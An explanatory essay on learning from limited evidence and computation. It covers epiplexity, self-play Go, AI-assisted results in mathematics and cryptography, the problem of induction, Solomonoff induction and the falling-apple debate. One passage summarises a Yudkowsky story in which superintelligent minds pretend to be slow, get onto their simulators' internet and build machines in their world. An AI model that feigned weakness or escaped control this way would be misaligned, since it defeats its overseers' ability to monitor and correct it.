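Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a reasoner can learn from data with a limited amount of computation. They look for the shortest description of the data in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and the extra bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The best program is

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

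where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the data X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures the structure that the reasoner can find. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to it.

A long string of alternating zeros and ones has very little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. A million coin tosses also have almost no epiplexity, but they have a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 100 random bits into a million, the result has only 100 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines the whole string. For a reasoner without the time to find the seed, the string has close to a million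 bits of time-bounded entropy and contains almost nothing to learn.

Finzi and colleagues use these measures to explain three apparent paradoxes, in which classical information theory seems to clash with experience:

- Applying a fixed procedure to data can't increase the information in it. Yet mathematicians learn from axioms, and computer-generated training data improve language models.
- The total information in two things doesn't depend on which comes first. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, and multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.
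- The best possible model of some data is the process that produced them, so a model would seem to have nothing to learn beyond that process. Yet a novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

In each case the classical statement is true of a reasoner with unlimited computation. To test the second statement, the researchers trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves first and then the final position, and others saw the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position was harder, but it led the models to learn more structure. These models later did better than the others at judging which side was ahead in a position, and about as well at chess puzzles.

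Another experiment, on the third paradox, shows a limit set by missing information and the computation needed to reach it. The researchers started with a row of 32 cells, each randomly set to 0 or 1, and applied rule 30 four times. At each step, this rule sets a cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They removed the first h cells from the starting row, showed the rest to a language model and trained it to predict the final row. Although the data can be generated just by running the rule forwards, the model has to work out what the missing cells might have been to predict the final row.

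The model's remaining uncertainty fell to h bits per row. No reasoner could do better, because the missing cells are equivalent to h coin tosses. The computation needed to reach this limit grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying every possible filling and discarding those that conflict with the final row as its cells appear. Three missing cells leave eight possible fillings, and ten leave 1,024.

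Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information, which is true in their sense of "information". But they acknowledge that a model can learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to a given task. In the experiment, the model had no way to recover the missing cells before it saw the result. Their estimates of epiplexity are also rough. The simpler method typically gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous one, although the two methods mostly rank data in the same order.

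### From the rules of Go to new mathematics

Go has simple rules but too many possible games to examine them all. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves. It used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, then improved on the suggestions by searching through possible continuations. After each round of games against itself, the program adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had rated highest and the results of the games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

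AlphaGo Zero learned Go through computation instead of from human games. Finzi and colleagues discuss its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess. A short text can describe the rules and the training method, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. The rules already implied all of this information, but a player with limited time can't derive it during a game.

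Computation didn't reveal everything the rules imply, either. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by playing itself. The opponent used odd tricks that human amateurs could counter.

AI systems settled many long-standing mathematical problems in 2026. One of them, the Jacobian conjecture, had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that turn a list of, say, three numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different points close enough together never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, points far apart never do either, and a second map of the same kind can always undo the first.

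The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026 that this was false. He works at Anthropic and had found a counterexample using its model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. His map turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but it is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

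Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains why brute force was unlikely to work in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the three formulas have 360 in total. The determinant could have degree 18, so more than a thousand of its coefficients must be zero for it to be constant.

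Tao also gives an explanation that makes the map look less miraculous. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication, restricted so that nearby pairs never give the same result. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, in which a complicated surface turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates.

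The counterexample was also news, which is a different kind of information from a mathematical fact. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from that week, describes asking Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. In principle, the model could have worked out that the conjecture was false, since this follows from ordinary algebra, but not that Alpöge had announced a counterexample two days earlier.

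Cryptography also has many closed questions, because designers publish their methods in full and the published description already contains any mathematical flaw. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens it. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

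### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Published numbers are sometimes enough to answer a question about the past, without witnesses or archives. Software uses a method called ECDSA to confirm that a website or a program is genuine. The method relies on elliptic curves, equations that make certain calculations easy to do and very hard to reverse. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of standard curves, each with a 160-bit number called a seed. Anyone can reproduce part of a curve's equation by putting its seed through a hash function, which scrambles the seed in a fixed way.

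The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. But the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording.

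The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for the original sentences thought to have been hashed to produce the published seeds of the NIST elliptic curves. He appealed to people who crack passwords because the task looked like theirs: guess a sentence, add a counter, hash it and compare the result with the published seed. The comparison would have identified the right sentence immediately, but three years later *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that no such sentence existed.

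In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the question to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory. It had the answer in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises Anthropic's account of the method:

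1. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, of the kind that comes with the programming language C.
2. It split the seeds into 32-bit blocks and noticed that in some seeds every block began with a zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810. One common generator produces 31-bit numbers, which would leave exactly such a zero.
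3. That generator holds a 48-bit number, its state. To get the next state, it multiplies by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after a division. The seeds of the main curves reveal only part of each state, so Claude used a standard mathematical technique to recover the rest.
4. The calculation also works backwards. Claude stepped back to the state in which the generator had started, which turned out to be a reading of the computer's clock.

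The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves, came from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. That seed was the 1,842nd candidate the program tried. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and reproduced the published seeds.

Chance can't plausibly explain the matches. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if we allow any of the first 10,000 candidates after each possible clock reading, there are only about 2^39 combinations, compared with 2^160 possible seeds. The probability that any of them would match a given seed by chance is less than 1 in 10^36, and Owen reports that all ten seeds of this type match. The limited choice of seeds also makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. One suggested way to plant a weakness needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, and Valsorda calculates that the clock readings left barely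 30.

An ordinary computer could probably try all those combinations in a day or so, so the searchers lacked the right hypothesis rather than computing power. Claude may have benefited because the prompt didn't mention the sentence, although the story was public and the model could have seen it in training. Claude also needed to know how 1990s generators worked, which isn't in the seeds. Thinking often helps by applying such stored knowledge to a problem.

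Some of the history is still unknown. The program passed over about half the seeds that would have worked, including the 876th candidate in the run that produced P-256. Valsorda considered several explanations, such as a bug, but none fitted well. Four seeds for another type of curve give dates in February 1984, but doubling their clock readings gives 17 April 1998. Owen says Anthropic suspects the program halved the clock reading. The later date fits the other seeds much better, but it rests on an inference about the program.

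### Guesses that can be checked

For both the Jacobian map and the seeds, the given material fixed the answer, and anyone could confirm it without measuring anything new. Bad guesses do little harm in this situation because checking eliminates them, and more computation lets a reasoner try more guesses. In most Go positions, nobody can check whether a move is the best possible one. But playing a game to the end shows who won, and AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of such results.

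An answer can be fixed and still be hard to confirm. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof, because no number of examples would have established it. The same applies to the two-dimensional version, which remains open. Anyone who found a counterexample could demonstrate it quickly, but a long search that found none would not prove the conjecture.

A cipher called the one-time pad makes checking impossible. The sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount, using a secret key as long as the message, and never uses the key again. Suppose a spy intercepts six letters. One key turns them into MONDAY, another into FRIDAY and another into SUNDAY, and all the keys were equally likely. If she tries every key, she gets every possible string of six letters, with nothing to show which is the message. The letters she intercepted don't change her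 probability for each day. A faster computer would only produce the same list sooner, so to learn the day she would need the key.

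## What a reasoner must assume before it sees evidence

Someone who tries to predict from experience without assuming anything is in the same position as the spy with the one-time pad, who learned nothing from her six letters because every key was equally likely. Past observations are compatible with any next observation, so by themselves they can't favour one prediction over another.

The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume considered two kinds of argument for this expectation and found that neither works. Logic can't establish it, because bread could stop nourishing people without any contradiction. Experience shows that such expectations have usually come true, but this supports the next one only if the future resembles the past, which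 is what the argument needs to establish.

In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman showed that even a guarantee that the future resembles the past would not be enough to predict what comes next. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. The next emerald will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. A reasoner has to decide which patterns to expect before it can learn anything from the emeralds.

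### Three berries and no free lunch

Suppose a hiker finds red, blue and white berries and knows only that each colour is either safe (S) or poisonous (P). In the order red, blue, white, the eight possibilities are SSS, SSP, SPS, SPP, PSS, PSP, PPS and PPP. She eats a red berry and a blue one and stays well, which leaves SSS and SSP. If all eight possibilities were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so she has learned nothing about the white berry, and the probability that it is safe is still 50%.

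Now suppose she had thought it likely that berries on this hillside are all alike, and so had given SSS and PPP a probability of 1/4 each and divided the other half equally among the remaining six, for 1/12 each. After the same two berries, the probability that the white one is safe is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 75%. The evidence is the same, so the whole difference comes from her prior.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of the first result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If all possible functions count equally, every learning method has the same average error on cases outside its data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the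 earlier ones. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from its training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who keeps the worst instead. The theorem implies that she does just as well when results are averaged over all functions. Wolpert admits that cases in which she wins are hard to construct, but says nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that would justify the usual practice.

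Critics object to counting all functions equally. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next case remains a coin toss however many cases the learner has seen. Wolpert replies that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world. He also thinks anyone who favours a particular method must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason to weight the possibilities equally. They defend a weaker result that needs no weighting: any rule that draws conclusions from data alone fails in some situation where another rule succeeds.

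Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share much of their structure and that neural networks favour the kind of solution that fits it. The success of these networks on very different tasks supports this. This match explains why learning works, but people could discover it only by observing the world, so it doesn't show that a learner can do without assumptions.

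### Programs as hypotheses

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for every kind of prediction. His method, Solomonoff induction, works like this:

1. Write the observations as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and treat each of its programs as a hypothesis about what is producing the string.
3. Give a program of n bits the weight 2^−n, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of getting the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
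4. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations.
5. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

Suppose the string so far is ten zeros, and only two programs fit. One has 20 bits and prints zeros forever. The other prints ten zeros and then ones, and has 28 bits because it also has to count to ten. The first program has 2^8, or 256, times the weight of the second, so the probability of another zero is 256/257, or 99.6%. A real calculation would include infinitely many programs, but the short ones would have most of the weight.

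The method also copes with random sources, such as a biased coin. Let μ be the true source, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. At step t, let M_t be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to a 1, and let μ_t be the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error is limited, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) presents in this form:

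E[Σ (M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2) / 2

The sum covers the whole infinite sequence. If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the total is at most about 35. Each prediction that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25, so on average the sequence can contain no more than 138 such predictions.

The proof rests on one observation. The method mixes all the hypotheses, and the true source has a weight of about 2^−K in the mixture. The mixture therefore gives any string x at least 2^−K times its true probability, so that

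−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

A user of the method is at most K bits more surprised, in total, than somebody who knew the source all along. Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, limits the squared error at each step to (ln 2)/2 times the extra surprise expected at that step, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this method solves the problem of induction. They imagine a sequence that repeats one image, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is enormous before the first image, but once that image has appeared, the bound on all future error is tiny, because a very short program can copy it. If the future will be quite different from the past, the bound stays large. They say the method therefore doesn't need Hume's assumption that nature is uniform. But they admit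 that there is generally no way to know how similar the future will be, so a user can't tell whether most of the errors are over.

Solomonoff induction is an attractive model of a perfect reasoner, and Yudkowsky's claim about three frames of a falling apple relies on a reasoner of roughly this kind. But its preference for short programs may matter less than it seems. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if a prior gives the true source weight w, the extra surprise is at most −log₂ w bits. The guarantee comes from giving every computable source some weight, and he doubts that simplicity adds anything to it. With a different prior, the reasoner would learn other sources quickly.

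### Why the ideal predictor is out of reach

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print the required string. Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1963 that also rules out any substitute that has the same guarantee and that a computer could run. For any predictor that runs on a computer, a second program can calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and then print whichever bit has the lower probability. The predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance, although the program that prints the sequence is not much longer than the predictor's own. Every AI system that runs on a computer therefore has patterns it cannot learn but another program could predict perfectly.

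A computer can approximate Solomonoff induction by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer, so advice to approximate it excludes no computable method. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) nonetheless got useful results in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training neural networks on the output of random programs. Larger networks did better, and large ones transferred what they had learned to other tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that models trained first on randomly generated data learned real data faster and generalised better. A learner can apparently acquire some good habits of prediction without observing the world, but it still needs a source of facts about the world.

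Another difficulty is that the length of a hypothesis's program depends on the choice of universal computer. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that one computer may need a longer program for "ten zeros, then ones" than for "zeros forever", while another, with a built-in command for the first, needs a longer program for the second. Goodman's emeralds raise the same problem, because "grue" needs a long definition in English, but "green" would need one in a language that had "grue" as a basic word.

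The usual reply is that any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so program lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. That limit is fixed, but it can be large. A translator of 1,000 bits can add 347 to the bound on total squared error, and for a short string the two computers can give almost completely different answers. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting everything the reasoner already knows, perhaps all of science, in front of the new observations. This makes the string long enough that the choice of computer hardly matters. The remedy is sensible, but it makes good predictions depend on a large body of earlier evidence.

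Solomonoff's guarantee also assumes that a computer could calculate the true source's probabilities. The statistician Mark Schervish objected that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computational limits of statisticians. But Rathmanner and Hutter note that even if the source is uncomputable, Solomonoff's method will do well if any computable predictor does, with some additional error that depends on the length of that predictor.

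### When different priors lead to the same opinion

Even if every reasoner needs a prior and nobody can prove which is right, enough evidence often makes the choice unimportant. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla watch a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Before any tosses, Ann gives the two-headed coin a probability of 50%, Ben gives it 1% and Carla gives it zero. After ten heads in a row, Ann is at 99.9% and Ben is at 91%. After 20, Ben is at 99.99%, but Carla is still at zero and thinks the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads. No number of heads can prove her wrong, because a fair coin can produce a run of any length, though long runs are rare.

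David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has a positive probability under P also has one under Q. When this condition holds, the first person can be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they see the same evidence:

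sup |P(D | x₁…x_t) − Q(D | x₁…x_t)| → 0

D ranges over all events, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* calls this largest difference the total variation distance. If P is the true source rather than a person's opinion, the theorem shows that the second person's predictions will approach the truth. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

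Ann's opinions do not meet the condition with respect to Carla's, because Ann thinks the coin may come up heads forever and Carla gives that a probability of zero. As the run of heads gets longer, Ann becomes almost certain that every future toss will be heads, while Carla still gives this no chance, so their disagreement grows toward the maximum possible even though they see the same evidence.

The truth can also lie outside everyone's hypothesis space. Suppose the coin is rigged to alternate between heads and tails. After the first tail, all three agree that it must be fair, and they go on giving each toss a 50% chance of heads, although each result can be predicted from the one before. They agree because they all left out the possibility of alternation at the start, so their agreement is not evidence that the coin is fair.

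Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. It also covers only predictions about what people will observe. Two people could agree on exactly how many children will both play violent games and be aggressive, yet never agree on which causes the other.

Neth uses the theorem to pose a dilemma for Solomonoff induction. The uncomputable versions, once adjusted to be proper probabilities, all satisfy the theorem's condition with respect to each other, so the choice of computer eventually stops mattering. But Putnam's argument implies that every computable approximation gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and their predictions may then differ forever. Defenders of the method therefore cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a usable predictor unless they add assumptions that the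 method was meant to avoid.

### Reasoning power and accumulated knowledge

Solomonoff's theory measures knowledge and priors in the same unit, bits, so it can be used to test the common idea that an intelligence has raw reasoning power before it knows anything. If a source takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits for someone with the right textbook, the textbook reduces the bound on total squared error from 347 to 35. A prior that already favoured that source would do the same without a textbook. Computing speed is separate from knowledge, but a good prior can contain as much information about the world as a library.

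In the 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum and others built expert systems, programs that applied a simple method of inference to hundreds of rules from specialists. One of them, MYCIN, recommended treatments for blood infections. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) concluded from such systems that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well, which they called the knowledge principle. To handle unexpected situations, they thought, it would also need very general knowledge to fall back on and facts from distant subjects to use in analogies.

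Douglas Lenat had already begun to build such a store. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that existing software was brittle when given problems its builders had not foreseen, and that adding knowledge took too much labour. Lenat planned to have people enter common sense by hand until the system, Cyc, had enough knowledge to learn by itself. After four decades it contained about 30 million statements, but it had not become the general intelligence he hoped for. This is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but weak evidence against the knowledge principle, because language models, which had absorbed far more knowledge from text, later succeeded where Cyc had failed.

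The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. Hanson found it plausible that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that most of intelligence is accumulated content. If so, a new AI system could not get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would have to gather or buy most of what it needed to know. Yudkowsky put much more weight on architecture, arguing that human brains resemble those of chimpanzees and are only about three times as large, yet humans have been to the Moon.

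That comparison supports both of them. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to talk, so access to content is not enough. But no human could have reached the Moon without centuries of other people's physics and engineering. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players in days without studying their games. There, architecture and computation did replace content, but Go is a closed problem whose rules supplied everything the program needed.

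In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with built-in human knowledge. He recalls that when a computer used massive search to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess were dismayed. He describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

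Only the board games in this list show that computation can succeed without outside knowledge. Speech recognition improved when programs learned from large collections of recordings, which contain far more knowledge about speech than linguists had written down. Sutton gives strong evidence about how a machine should acquire knowledge, but he doesn't show that it can succeed with less.

Language models fit this reading. Their knowledge comes mostly from human text, as Hanson would expect, and they acquired it by a general method with enormous computing power, as Sutton would expect. Architecture mattered too, because earlier programs that learned from text could do much less with it. One training process supplies both the facts and the skill at using them, so we can't tell from a higher test score which of the two improved.

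Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI systems must go beyond human data and learn from their own interactions and observations, as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises it. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker.

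The proof checker could check each attempt without evidence from the world, so AlphaProof closely resembles AlphaGo Zero. In most other fields, learning from experience means collecting new evidence. This could free a machine from the limits of what people have written, but the machine would get feedback only as fast as events in the world produced it. A system that learned medicine this way would have to wait to see which patients recovered.

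## The falling apple: how far three observations can go

A learner that has to wait for new evidence can also try to infer more from the evidence it already has. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, which contains the claim about three frames of a falling apple, is mostly a short story about how much more a learner might infer this way.

### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night people see the stars begin to change, one every 1.005 seconds. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people read the sequence as a string of ones and zeros.

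They soon find that the digits form groups of 32 and that neighbouring groups are much alike. The second group differs from the first in only 7 digits. At the 16,385th digit the message almost starts to repeat itself, which suggests a picture with 512 groups in each row. After 256 rows, or about a month and a half, the stars stop flickering. The grid contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed rules. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, the scientists sometimes show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

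Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the next step of any of the leading automata. The third grid, after another ten years, provides information about acceleration and forces the physicists to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The first four grids together hold about 17 million bits, or about two megabytes.

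Much later, people realise that the pictures show tentacled aliens trying to teach them the word "rock", and that their own universe is probably a simulation on an alien computer. They pretend to be slow, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and build tiny machines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years for the humans but about three days for the aliens. The humans in the story represent a superintelligence, and the aliens represent us.

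### The claim and the limits Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He then claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. It might guess the theory from the first frame, if it saw a bent blade of grass. His wording is more careful than many retellings, since he says the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

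He gives two reasons. The physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and mathematicians often develop the tools for a theory before anyone needs them. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used them.

Yudkowsky also accepts three limits on what any reasoner can learn:

- One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.
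- A redundant message conveys no more than a compressed version of it.
- A bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two have zero correlation across the worlds the reasoner considers probable.

The word "expected" matters in the first of these. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a total probability of q. A 1 eliminates the other hypotheses, with probability 1 − q, and a 0 eliminates these. The expected loss is therefore

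q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is never more than one half. If q is 1%, a 1 would eliminate 99% of the probability, but the reasoner expects such a surprise only once in a hundred times, so the expected loss is about 2%.

The story's grid illustrates redundancy. If neighbouring groups typically differ in 7 digits out of 32, each group adds at most about 24 bits of information to the one before it. The grid then holds at most 3.2 million bits instead of 4.2 million.

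In the last limit, "correlation" has to mean dependence of any kind, because two quantities can have a statistical correlation of zero and still carry information about each other. This limit matters most for the apple because a frame may contain millions of bits, but only those that depend on the law of gravity can help anyone find that law.

Yudkowsky thinks all these limits are far beyond anything his fictional scientists achieve. To picture them, he imagines an infinitely powerful computer that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those containing an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order. He would like to say that no mind will ever come close to this, but he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on a superintelligence. He would still bet on this limit at moderate odds.

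The story supports the webcam claim less than it may seem to, because its scientists already have centuries of physics and the experience of living in a world with objects and motion. A machine that has seen only three frames has nothing but its prior and whatever mathematics it can work out.

### What titotal grants

The most detailed reply comes from titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics. titotal takes the claim to mean that a machine with no other information would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal considers the weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations, but finds it uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could write them too.

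titotal grants that the machine can decode the image file. Two frames of a slightly rotated apple could then be enough to infer that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. The marks near its centre move further than those near its edges, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A third frame could show that objects don't always move at a steady speed.

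After that, titotal argues, each frame adds less because the frames are so alike. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 21st adds almost nothing. Extra pixels can be just as useless, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records little more than a toy camera would.

With three frames, the machine can't establish that the acceleration is constant. A parabola will fit any three heights recorded at different times, so the apple's heights give one estimate of its acceleration but can't show whether the acceleration changes. At 30 frames a second, gravity puts the apple in the third frame about 1.1 centimetres below where it would have been at constant velocity. A fourth frame would provide the first check, as the fourth grid does in the story.

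### The pull between two apples

According to Newton's law, two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant of nature. An apple falls because the Earth attracts it, but the webcam doesn't show the Earth as a whole. If it shows two apples, they fall side by side without any visible pull towards each other. To a machine that doesn't know about the Earth, titotal argues, this looks like evidence against Newton.

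The attraction is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, it is

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds in empty space, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the two would meet after about 30 hours. titotal's figure for the acceleration is more than ten times too low, so titotal calculated that each apple would move 0.1 nanometres in that time and that they would meet after five days.

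Even after the correction, the attraction between the apples is too weak for the machine to detect. During a one-metre fall, which takes less than half a second, it would move each apple sideways by about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help either, because air flowing around the two apples could consistently push them together.

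Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. He hung a rod with weights on it from a thin wire, which twisted very slightly when lead balls of about 160 kilograms attracted the weights. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal argues that scientists found the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time with equipment built for the purpose, and that nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

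### Many laws for the same fall

Even a perfect measurement of constant acceleration would fit many laws. titotal suggests that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would count heavily against this explanation.

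Commenters on titotal's post found the unseen body less outlandish. They argued that any sensible reasoner would suppose the world continues beyond the edge of the picture, and could easily think of a planet once it had thought of attraction between masses. The inverse-square form is also natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly in all directions covers a sphere whose area grows with r², so its strength falls as 1/r². titotal agreed that this makes the inverse-square law worth considering, but asked where the frames show that gravity varies with distance at all.

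A webcam would record the same one-metre fall whether the apple followed constant acceleration, Newton's gravity or general relativity. Newton's gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the Earth, so after one metre the apple is about 50 nanometres lower than it would be under constant acceleration. If 480 rows of pixels cover that metre, each row covers about two millimetres, or 40,000 times that difference. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, which is about a nanometre at most over the same metre.

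The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (the figure in titotal's post is 38). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Einstein's theory also predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers tested this prediction during a solar eclipse.

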